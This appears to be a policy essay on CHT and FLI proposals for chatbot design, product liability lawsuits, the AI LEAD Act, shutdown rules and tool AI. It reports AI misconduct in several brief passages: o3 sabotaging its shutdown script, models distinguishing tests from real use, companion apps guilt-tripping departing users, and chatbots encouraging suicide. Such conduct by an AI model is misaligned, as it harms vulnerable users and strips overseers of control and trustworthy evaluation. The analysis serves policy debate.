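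The Center for Humane Technology's *Prompt to personalize LLMs to dehumanize AI* (2026) gives a good idea of the design she would get instead. Users can give this text to an existing chatbot to instruct it not to simulate emotions or personal experiences, not to try to form bonds, to be clear about its limits, and to refer the user to a qualified person when there are signs of mental health trouble. Her chatbot would no longer have a life story or claim to have missed her. CHT also wants limits on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and on features that prolong conversations, so the chatbot would also stop agreeing automatically and asking last-minute questions.

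Carlton also counts first-person speech among the human-like features, but the prompt doesn't forbid it. In one version, the user tells the chatbot "I value your help". Never using the word "I" would make many answers clumsy, and it may matter less to a lonely teenager than never declaring affection.

A voluntary prompt is least useful to the people most at risk, because a girl who likes her chatbot's affection has no reason to turn it off. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* proposes making the non-personified version the default for minors, which seems a better approach.

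The Center for Humane Technology (CHT)'s guide doesn't set a pass mark for the tests. Testers could pose as 14-year-olds in long conversations and count how often the chatbot claims to have feelings, discourages them from confiding in a parent or fails to respond properly to talk of suicide. This would take days at most. Finding out whether real users become dependent would take weeks, and companies often revise their models before such a study could finish. CHT's *Humane Product Design* describes the group's own "AI psychosocial evaluations", which aim to measure products' real-world effects. Regulators would probably need both kinds of test, with the slower one continuing after release.

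Protecting her also requires knowing that she is 14. Harris welcomes the age checks that Apple has added to its devices, but checking everyone's age means collecting more information about everyone, which is hard to reconcile with CHT's principle on privacy. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from a think tank generally sympathetic to the technology industry, opposes universal age checks. It proposes that parents opt in to a "child flag" on a device's user account. This protects adults' privacy but does nothing for a child whose parents never set the flag.

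Campos-Castillo, a researcher, warned in The State News (2026), Michigan State University's student newspaper, that reminders in chatbots, though intended as a safeguard, may carry additional risks. These risks would fall unevenly, because people often turn to chatbots when they lack social support or medical care. Some teenagers could find it painful to be reminded that the chatbot is not a person, even if the reminder is useful to others.

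### The evidence on emotional dependence

The Center for Humane Technology's guide supports its case by citing the deaths of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, whose families sued chatbot companies. It also cites a health advisory from the American Psychological Association and OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of mental health emergencies each week.

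These are serious reasons for concern, but they don't show how often chatbots cause harm. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 of 800 million people. Any product this popular will have some users with psychosis, so we can't tell from this figure how many people ChatGPT made ill and how many were already ill.

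Randomised trials are better for this purpose. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, who randomly assigned 981 adults to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. The voice chatbots, which are arguably more human-like than text, at first appeared to reduce loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

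Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested human-like design more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In trials with 3,532 participants, they altered a model's internal workings to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. People grew most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking version, and a month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. The attachment finding strongly supports CHT's claim that attachment depends on design choices. It also suggests that people don't necessarily grow most attached to the most human-like setting.

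The best evidence against a single feature concerns how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells in popular apps and found that the apps responded with guilt, teasing hints or similar tactics in more than a third of them. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. However, an earlier study by De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness over a week.

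These trials enrolled adults, but CHT's strongest demands concern children. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) recommends limits on human-like design for teenagers, based on a synthesis of developmental science and consultations, not an experiment. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind judge that the effects of human-like AI are often benign, but warn that emotional attachment can lead users to rely on it too much and give up privacy.

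There is therefore good experimental support for a rule against chatbots manipulating users who say goodbye, and some support for a rule against chatbots declaring affection. A ban on everything that makes a chatbot seem human would go well beyond what the trials support. There is a reasonable case for acting to protect minors before there is better evidence, because a company can make a chatbot less affectionate toward teenagers and still let it help them with homework.

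### What "augment, not replace" would mean

The fourth principle of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) is that AI shouldn't automate away meaningful work. CHT says AI companies treat mass job loss as an inevitable side effect. Furlong argues that losing work would deprive people of purpose even if a safety net replaced their wages. The roadmap proposes, as both a norm and a goal for designers, that AI should "augment human labor, not replace it".

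Some economists find this attractive. Erik Brynjolfsson argues that AI working alongside people would produce more innovation and wider economic benefits than AI that imitates them, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. But his argument is about the economy's general direction, and an individual employer can take little guidance from it.

A designer can't make a product that only augments workers, because the result depends on demand and on what the employer decides. In a study of about 5,000 customer-support workers, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that AI suggestions raised the number of problems each worker solved per hour by about 15%. Most people would call this augmentation, but it also means that a call centre with 100 staff could handle the same number of calls with 87. With the same software, the manager could dismiss 13 people, shorten everyone's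 hours or answer more calls.

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) proposes laws that would give tax breaks to companies that keep and train workers, and make AI companies bear some of the cost of displacement. Tax officials would need to know how many people a firm would have employed without AI, because a growing firm might collect the credit for staff it was going to keep anyway, and a shrinking firm might blame its job cuts on falling sales. A start-up that used AI from its first day would never have replaced any of its own workers, even if it drove a competitor with 500 employees out of business. If a firm used models from three AI companies and then cut jobs in a recession, someone would have to decide how much of the job loss was due to each company's model and how much to the recession. CHT's guide doesn't name a body to make these judgements.

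During the pandemic, Congress created a tax credit for employers that kept staff, with much simpler eligibility tests, such as whether a firm's revenue had fallen. By September 2023, the Internal Revenue Service had received so many dubious claims that it stopped processing new ones.

Furlong's broader idea, a tax system that favours spending on labour, is more workable. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate above 25%, and equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. Congress could narrow that gap by lowering payroll taxes or reducing deductions for equipment, and nobody would have to decide whether a machine had replaced a worker. Either change would be imprecise, since it would also raise the relative cost of tractors and hospital scanners.

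CHT also wants states to fund apprenticeships that lead directly to jobs and to provide benefits for displaced workers. These policies don't require a definition of augmentation either. They fall short of the principle because they would do more to help people adapt to automation than to prevent it, but Furlong says no single policy will change the incentives.

### The five mandates of 2026

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) followed the roadmap with a report on what AI should not be allowed to erode. CHT's *Announcing the “Preserving What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI” Working Group* explains the shift in emphasis. Carlton called regulating companies "just one part of the equation" and also wanted new rights for people.

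The Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Human* lists the 12 members of the working group, five of them from law faculties. None of the 12 has a title in psychology or psychiatry, which is surprising given the subject. A reader of the announcement complained that artists and writers were missing too.

The group agreed on five mandates:

- The law should prohibit "dangerous and deceptive" human-like designs.
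- AI products should prompt people to think instead of thinking for them by default.
- AI should not monitor or steer people's thoughts and emotional states.
- Companies should not copy or use a person's identity without consent.
- AI systems should augment human work, not replace it.

The mandates on identity and work largely repeat the roadmap. The one on human-like design is broader in that it covers adults, whereas the roadmap's summary asks for special protections for children and teenagers, but the words "dangerous and deceptive" limit its scope. In its material for viewers of *The AI Doc*, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) had said that companies must not design AI to mimic humanity at all. A legislator would need to know which of these three rules CHT wants, since the strictest would affect nearly every chatbot on sale.

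The mandate on thinking is the most useful addition. The Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Deeply Human in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that people who hand whole tasks to a chatbot lose the slow work through which they form judgements. Bastani and colleagues found experimental support for this when they gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this decline in exam performance.

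OpenAI has offered this kind of study mode since July 2025, but students can switch it off. The mandate would presumably make this mode the default, much as a non-personified chatbot would be the default for minors.

This mandate reflects the working group's broader view that "friction", meaning effort and discomfort, gives relationships and achievements much of their worth. This is persuasive for learning algebra or making up after an argument, but much less so for filling in an insurance form, or for someone whose disability makes writing painful. A designer would need some way to tell which effort is worth keeping, and people will disagree about that.

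The mandate against monitoring emotional states is the hardest to reconcile with CHT's other proposals. A chatbot can't refer a suicidal teenager to a counsellor unless it detects that she is in distress, and encouraging her to call someone is a way of steering her. CHT presumably objects to companies that use such information to sell things or prolong conversations. A workable law would have to permit detection for safety, forbid companies from using the information for advertising or engagement, and limit how long they could keep it.

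## How would product liability make AI companies answer for harm?

CHT would mainly use product liability to get the clear accountability that Furlong put first, and FLI's declaration also calls for developers to be liable. Product liability needs no new agency, because injured people enforce it by suing. American courts have applied it to cars, drugs and toys for decades, but they are still deciding whether it covers chatbots.

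### How a claim works

A person who sues a manufacturer generally has to prove that the thing that hurt them was a product, that it had a defect when the company sold it, that the defect caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

A product can be defective in its manufacturing, its design or its warnings. A cracked brake pipe in one car is a manufacturing defect, while a design defect affects every car of that model. Lawsuits over chatbots mostly allege bad design and missing warnings.

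To win a negligence claim, the injured person must also show that the company was careless. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* explains that courts consider how foreseeable and serious the risk was and how burdensome the safeguards would have been. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm from a defective product no matter how careful it was. If the brake pipe cracked despite the best inspections in the industry, the driver would probably lose a negligence claim but could still win under strict liability.

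The difference is smaller for design defects. Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump White House on AI, explains in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that since 1998 influential guidance for judges has recommended judging designs by a "risk-utility" test, which is closer to negligence. States vary, though. In California, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, a family can argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Or it can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

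### A worked example of the risk-utility test

The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* adopts a version of this test. Jurors would weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the cost of a safer design and any loss of usefulness.

The numbers in this example are invented. A companion app has two million teenage users, and its chatbot stays in character even when a user talks about suicide. The family's expert proposes a version that drops the character and gives the number of a crisis line. The existing design leads to four deaths a year, and the alternative would prevent two of them. If jurors value each life at $10 million, the alternative would avoid $20 million of harm a year.

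The safer design would cost $3 million a year to build and test. It would also interrupt 500,000 harmless conversations, such as those about song lyrics or *Romeo and Juliet*, which adds $2 million at $4 per interruption. New harms, such as teenagers who stop confiding in anyone after an interruption, add another $1 million. In total, the safer design would cost $6 million and avoid $20 million of harm, so the original design is defective.

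If the alternative would prevent only one death every five years, it avoids $2 million of harm a year, and the company wins. Only the estimate of how well the alternative works has changed, and each side would hire experts to argue over that estimate. Jurors rarely write out a sum like this, but they weigh the same factors.

### Product, service or speech

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If courts agree, families could not sue under strict liability. Fathom explains that negligence rules generally govern intangible services, so families could still sue but would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

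Treating a chatbot's output as speech could protect companies more, because the First Amendment limits damages awards as well as legislation. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopaedia, holding that product liability does not cover the ideas in a book. But courts have treated aeronautical charts as products, because pilots use them much like a compass. A chatbot resembles the encyclopaedia when it writes an essay but is more like the chart when it guides someone through a task.

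Families' lawyers therefore try to sue over features rather than words. The same appeals court set a useful precedent in 2021, when it let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed. Their sons had died in a high-speed crash, and the parents blamed the filter, not anything that users had posted.

### The Character.AI case

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. He became deeply attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones* and died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. According to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, she alleged product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment, intentional infliction of emotional distress and violations of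 Florida's deceptive trade practices law.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot was a service that produced protected speech. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her reasoning that the app was a product for claims arising from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia could sue over the app's failure to check users' ages, for example. Conway dismissed only the emotional distress claim, according to Futurism.

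On free speech, Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". But she found that the company could assert its users' right to receive that output, the Free Speech Center reported. Conway left open whether the First Amendment applies, so the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, went too far in taking the ruling to mean that it does not.

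FIRE, a free-speech group, objected to the ruling for the opposite reason. Its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory" and says the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

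The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) says in *Policy in Action* that it "helped launch" litigation against OpenAI, Character.AI and Google. It was not Garcia's law firm, but Carlton responded to the ruling jointly with Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, in CHT's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*.

### The Raine case and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. According to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents, Matthew and Maria, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son to harm himself and told him how. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that their strict liability claim relies on the test of what an ordinary customer would expect. CHT's podcast producers say the organisation worked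 on this case too.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, that he had thought about suicide before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including Raine's, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen by July and that the families' lawyers expected at least 50. On 1 December The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33. The Raine case had not reached trial, and the judge had not yet decided whether ChatGPT is a product.

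*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October. A federal judge has refused to pause a suit against the company over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle by statute whether AI systems are products. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a bill to do so in September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would let an injured person sue a developer in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about what the product does. It would also make the developer strictly liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if the developer had taken "all possible care".

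Several details favour families. The risks of a chatbot would count as non-obvious to anyone under 18, so a company could not easily excuse a missing warning. Companies could not use their terms and conditions to waive liability. People would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. For a child, the four years would not start until adulthood. States could keep their own stronger protections.

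The bill is less clear about how to prove a bad design. Someone who alleges careless design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed. The strict liability claim has no such requirement, so plaintiffs' lawyers would probably prefer it, and courts would have to decide whether Congress meant to make it so much easier. The bill's definition of AI is also very broad, covering software that uses any "algorithmic or computational methods" to help make predictions or decisions, which could include a spreadsheet.

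The sponsors' list of supporters in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* includes Fairplay and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, but not CHT or FLI. However, the bill defines a developer as someone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, the exact words CHT had used in its framework. This suggests that the drafters borrowed from CHT, although both could have used an earlier text. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group.

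PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* shows the bill still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. An Illinois state senator introduced a similar bill in February 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026).

### CHT's own framework

CHT's 2024 framework, which it describes as "light-touch", is gentler on companies than the AI LEAD Act. It covers only "inherently dangerous" AI, meaning the most capable general models and systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, medical devices and elections. Developers would owe a duty of care in their designs and warnings. If they learned of a danger after release, they would have to act on it, for instance with an update or a recall.

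Developers would also publish an "AI Data Sheet", modelled on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals, listing the system's intended uses, training data, known risks and test results. A company that tested its system properly, reduced the risks and published the sheet would get a "rebuttable presumption" that it had acted reasonably, which means a court would assume so unless the injured person proved otherwise.

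That is a sensible bargain if the tests are demanding, but it could protect a company that only does the paperwork. The framework's narrow scope is a bigger problem. Its list of high-risk uses leaves out companion chatbots, and CHT took its definition of the most capable models from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which was aimed at threats such as biological weapons. Character.AI could well have argued that the framework did not apply to it.

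### What FLI adds

The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also calls for developers and deployers to be liable for defects, for misrepresenting what their systems can do and for inadequate safety controls. It adds that time limits for suing should allow for harms that emerge slowly, and that nobody who deploys an AI system should escape responsibility by blaming the system.

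The declaration's signatories also want criminal penalties for executives responsible for banned systems aimed at children, or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. Legislators would first have to decide whether a conviction requires proof that the executive knew about the danger. American food law offers two models. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. His fine was $250. In 2015 a peanut company's chief executive received 28 years in prison for knowingly shipping contaminated products. Long sentences are much easier to justify when prosecutors can prove that the executive knew about the danger.

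The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also tracks the litigation. Its *Dangerously close* announced the 2026 launch of Exhibit AI, a free site led by FLI's legal strategist, David Atkinson, that covers more than 200 cases. FLI has also filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside the dispute, in the New York Times' case against OpenAI. That case concerns copyright, so it won't settle who pays for injuries.

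### Why both groups oppose legal personhood

A legal person, such as a company, has its own rights or duties under the law. Carlton objects to giving AI this status on practical grounds, because if the law held the chatbot responsible, a grieving family might have to sue software that owns nothing while its maker kept the profits. FLI's signatories say that AI systems should not have personhood and that nobody should design systems that deserve it. Several states, including Utah, have already ruled out legal personhood for AI.

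Carlton also says companies are pushing for AI personhood, and cites Character.AI's free-speech defence as a "backdoor" attempt. Her example is weak because the company relied on its users' right to receive speech. That right doesn't imply that a chatbot is a person, just as readers' right to receive books doesn't imply that a book is a person.

There are serious arguments for giving AI legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. It also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which would have provided money to compensate victims. More than 150 experts objected that manufacturers would escape responsibility, and the Commission did not take up electronic personhood.

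In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue instead that AI systems should have rights to own property and make contracts if they develop goals of their own. In their view, if people could take everything from such systems at will, each side would have a reason to strike first. These rights would give the systems something to lose and a reason to trade peacefully.

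If AI systems became legal persons, a statute could still make their developers liable for harm, just as employers are liable for their employees' negligence at work even though employees are legal persons. The more fundamental disagreement with FLI is about shutdown. FLI wants people to be able to switch off every powerful system, which is harder if a system can own property and defend it in court.

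### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Suicide usually has several causes, and courts have often treated it as the person's own act, so that no one else's carelessness counts as the legal cause. OpenAI argues along these lines when it cites Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts. The families can reply that in California a defect need only be a substantial factor in a death, not its sole cause. They also have unusually good evidence, because the chat logs record what the chatbot told the person and when, though they can't prove what the person would have done without it.

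A chatbot's inner workings are also hard to explain, even for its developers. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) calls this "black box" problem the main challenge that AI poses for injury law. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan) suggests borrowing product liability's malfunction doctrine, which lets jurors infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened. The AI LEAD Act contains a similar rule, which would help a business whose AI agent deleted its files, since working software doesn't normally do that. The rule would do much less for a family bereaved by suicide, because people who have never used a chatbot also die that way.

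### The risk to lawful speech

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as an "integral and pervasive tool" for communicating and finding information. If courts leave AI output unprotected, a company that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide with a nurse or a novelist. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that Conway got the issue wrong.

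Supporters of liability can answer that the risk-utility test already counts lost usefulness against a safer design, and that families can sue over missing age checks without asking a court to judge anything a chatbot said. Separating design from speech in this way works well for features like age checks but badly for a chatbot's replies. In another suit, a young man told ChatGPT that he was about to end his life, and it sent him an approving farewell. His family can blame the training that made such a reply possible, but the reply itself is still words. Durbin and Hawley say in their bill that it does not implicate "expressive speech", but Congress cannot settle a constitutional question by statute. The courts will have to decide what counts as design and what counts as expression.

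### Open-weight models and small firms

Users often strip the safety training out of open-weight models, which companies release for download. The AI LEAD Act would excuse a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but a change doesn't qualify if the developer authorised it or could reasonably have anticipated it. A typical open licence authorises almost any change, so the developer would often still face strict liability and might stop releasing its models. One reply is that a company that cannot recall a model should test what happens when people remove the safeguards. Congress could also make whoever removes them liable for the resulting harm.

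Small firms could also be held liable. Under the AI LEAD Act, a court would normally dismiss a clinic that only uses a chatbot from the case if the developer was present and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the clinic could have to pay instead. CHT's framework exempts small businesses that deploy AI, but not those that develop it, and a firm that materially changes someone else's model counts as a developer. A five-person start-up could therefore lose its exemption by retraining a model for dentists. CHT could reasonably reply that an injury is just as bad when a small company causes it, but insurance may cost such a firm more than the retraining did.

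### Contracts or a compensation fund instead

Ball would rather have companies and their customers divide the risks by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms, so that customers would know in advance what they could recover. A reader of his newsletter replied that bystanders have no contract with the developer. One such bystander is a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack at Florida State University that killed her husband. A contract would not have helped her, but a judge can accept or reject the defence OpenAI has raised in a suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

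Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) discusses a no-fault fund, which could pay victims without requiring them to prove who was to blame. The United States already compensates people for some vaccine injuries this way, with money from a tax on each dose. Such a fund would pay families faster than the courts have. But if a company paid the same tax however safe its products were, it would have little reason to make them safer.

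### Harms that have never happened

Lawsuits can change designs before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats while Garcia's case was pending. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the changes can't be credited to the lawsuits alone.

Ball argues that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to put such extreme costs out of their minds. Even a manager who calculated those costs would spend too little on prevention. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year,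 and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention.

CHT replies that a liability law can set a standard of care before anyone knows whether a harm will occur. That helps only if someone enforces the standard in advance, because ordinary liability rules let people claim damages only after they have been hurt. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would have courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, but this works only if smaller accidents happen first. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) would use audits and transparency requirements to check, before any accident, that developers are meeting their duty of care. FLI's threat of prison might also deter an executive whose company could not pay for the damage, but prosecutors would still act only after the catastrophe. The declaration therefore demands independent review before anyone develops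 highly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control.

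## What does the Future of Life Institute propose, and could it be enforced?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants governments to stop anyone from building the most dangerous AI systems. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration lists what to prohibit or require. FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, explains in essays how governments could do this, mainly by limiting how much computation AI developers may use.

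### How the coalition wrote the declaration

FLI gathered about 90 people at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans in January 2026 without telling them who else was coming. They included church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an excerpt from The Verge's report. The Verge places the meeting in early January, but FLI's PDF of the declaration gives the dates 26–28 January. The coalition wrote the text at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026). None of the supporters Hardin names came from a leading AI company.

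Signing commits people to very little. In the PDF, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, and FLI alone puts its name to the preamble, which accuses companies of a "race to replace" people. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour body, also used the word "spirit" in a supplementary statement, which asks for stronger bargaining rights and warns against treating AI adoption as inevitable.

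By December 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. The individuals included Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, although FLI did not name him as an endorser at the launch. In November 2025 he had announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". His signature doesn't show that Microsoft would accept a ban on uncontrollable systems, because he can agree with the spirit of the ban if he thinks his own systems will be controllable.

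The published text has 33 principles, although some reports counted 34. FLI groups them into five themes, which cover human control of AI, limits on concentrated power, the protection of childhood, family and community life, personal freedom, and the accountability of AI companies.

Many of the principles overlap with CHT's roadmap, but a few are more specific. Before release, chatbot makers would have to test whether their product increases suicidal thoughts, worsens mental illness or escalates a crisis, which gives a regulator something to measure. An AI system doing the work of a doctor, lawyer or therapist would have the same duties as the professional, including disclosing conflicts of interest. Other principles are too vague to enforce, such as the one that developers should create "authentic value".

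### The strictest principles

The signatories repeat FLI's 2025 demand to prohibit superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Three other principles would affect systems that companies can build now.

The Future of Life Institute proposes that operators must be able to shut down any powerful AI system promptly. A company that runs a model only in its own data centres can already do this, though a shutdown might harm hospitals and banks that rely on the model. Nobody can shut down a model once thousands of people have downloaded copies. In May 2026, the institute noted that President Trump had voiced "some measure of support" for a kill switch.

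The Future of Life Institute proposes that developers must not design AI systems so that they can copy themselves, autonomously improve themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. The word "design" makes this rule hard to enforce. In 2025 the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sabotaged the script meant to switch it off, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Nobody had designed o3 to do that, so a regulator who had to prove intent would lose the case. A law would do better to forbid the release of any system that resists shutdown in testing.

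Even that depends on reliable test results. *Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit* (Bello, 2026), FLI's advice to governments meeting in India, acknowledges that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

The independent reviewers must have the power to prohibit a highly autonomous system before its development begins. At that stage they could examine the developer's plan, including the amount of computation, the training methods and the security against theft, but there would be no system to test. Nuclear regulators similarly review reactor designs before construction, but engineers can predict a reactor's behavior far better than AI developers can predict a new model's abilities.

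### Is AI already improving itself?

Deciding who has broken the rule against recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that then builds better AI again, is difficult. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) announced in November that Aguirre and Tegmark had signed a statement against Anthropic. FLI pointed to Anthropic's securities filing, which disclosed that its model Claude writes over 90% of the company's code. Anthropic also wrote that it "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration caused by AI.

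It isn't clear that any of this breaks the principle, because the wording covers only AI that improves itself "autonomously", and Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. If that supervision is enough to comply, a laboratory could simply have an engineer approve hundreds of changes a day. If it isn't, the principle forbids much ordinary research.

In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini models to search for better algorithms, had found improved ways to multiply matrices and schedule work in data centres. It had also sped up part of Gemini's own training, cutting total training time by 1%. A ban on AlphaEvolve would lose the new mathematics and the electricity savings along with the faster training. A ban only on using its results to train Gemini would be hard to police, because a faster way to multiply matrices helps almost every AI system.

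FLI has not published a threshold that separates AlphaEvolve from the recursive self-improvement it fears. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, asks governments to press for limits "until the research to make it safe has been done". Some of that research would presumably involve AI systems that do AI research, so a workable rule would need to exempt it. A regulator could more easily require named people to approve each new training run, and have inspectors check the logs for how much of the preceding research AI agents had done without those people.

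### What tool AI is

FLI proposes tool AI, built for specific purposes under human direction, as an alternative to superintelligence. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) gives the fullest account, though this long essay presents his own view rather than FLI's official position.

Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is autonomous, general and intelligent, meaning that it can carry out long tasks without much supervision, do many kinds of work, and match human experts. He thinks that systems with one or two of these properties are manageable, and that the acute danger comes from having all three at a high level. His proposal would therefore still allow self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and AlphaFold, which outperforms people at the single task of predicting the shapes of proteins and takes no actions in the world.

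The essay's ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, argues that people would "lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. Medical researchers with good tools could still speed up the search for cures, and developers could combine several limited systems under human oversight. Aguirre admits that cures for some diseases would come later, which he calls "a real cost". He accepts the delay because the benefits would still be available later, whereas losing control of a superintelligence might be permanent. The strength of this argument depends on how likely a disaster is, because patients who die in the meantime would never get those benefits.

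The engineering objection is more serious. A programmer can easily make a capable, general model autonomous by putting it in a loop that feeds its answers back as new instructions. A program called AutoGPT did this with GPT-4 about two weeks after the model's release. It worked badly, mainly because GPT-4 made too many mistakes, but the same approach works much better with newer models. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with a weak ability to plan, or models that avoid answering questions about what to do.

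Customers might not want controllable tools in place of autonomous agents. If a business buys an AI system to process invoices and it only answers questions, staff would still have to do much of the work. FLI proposes to make autonomy more expensive. It released a second set of essays, *A Better Path for AI*, in May 2026. Donline (2026), a signatory of the declaration, reposted what appears to be the launch text, which promises an "autonomy-responsibility framework" to give companies a financial reason to sell controllable tools instead of autonomous agents.

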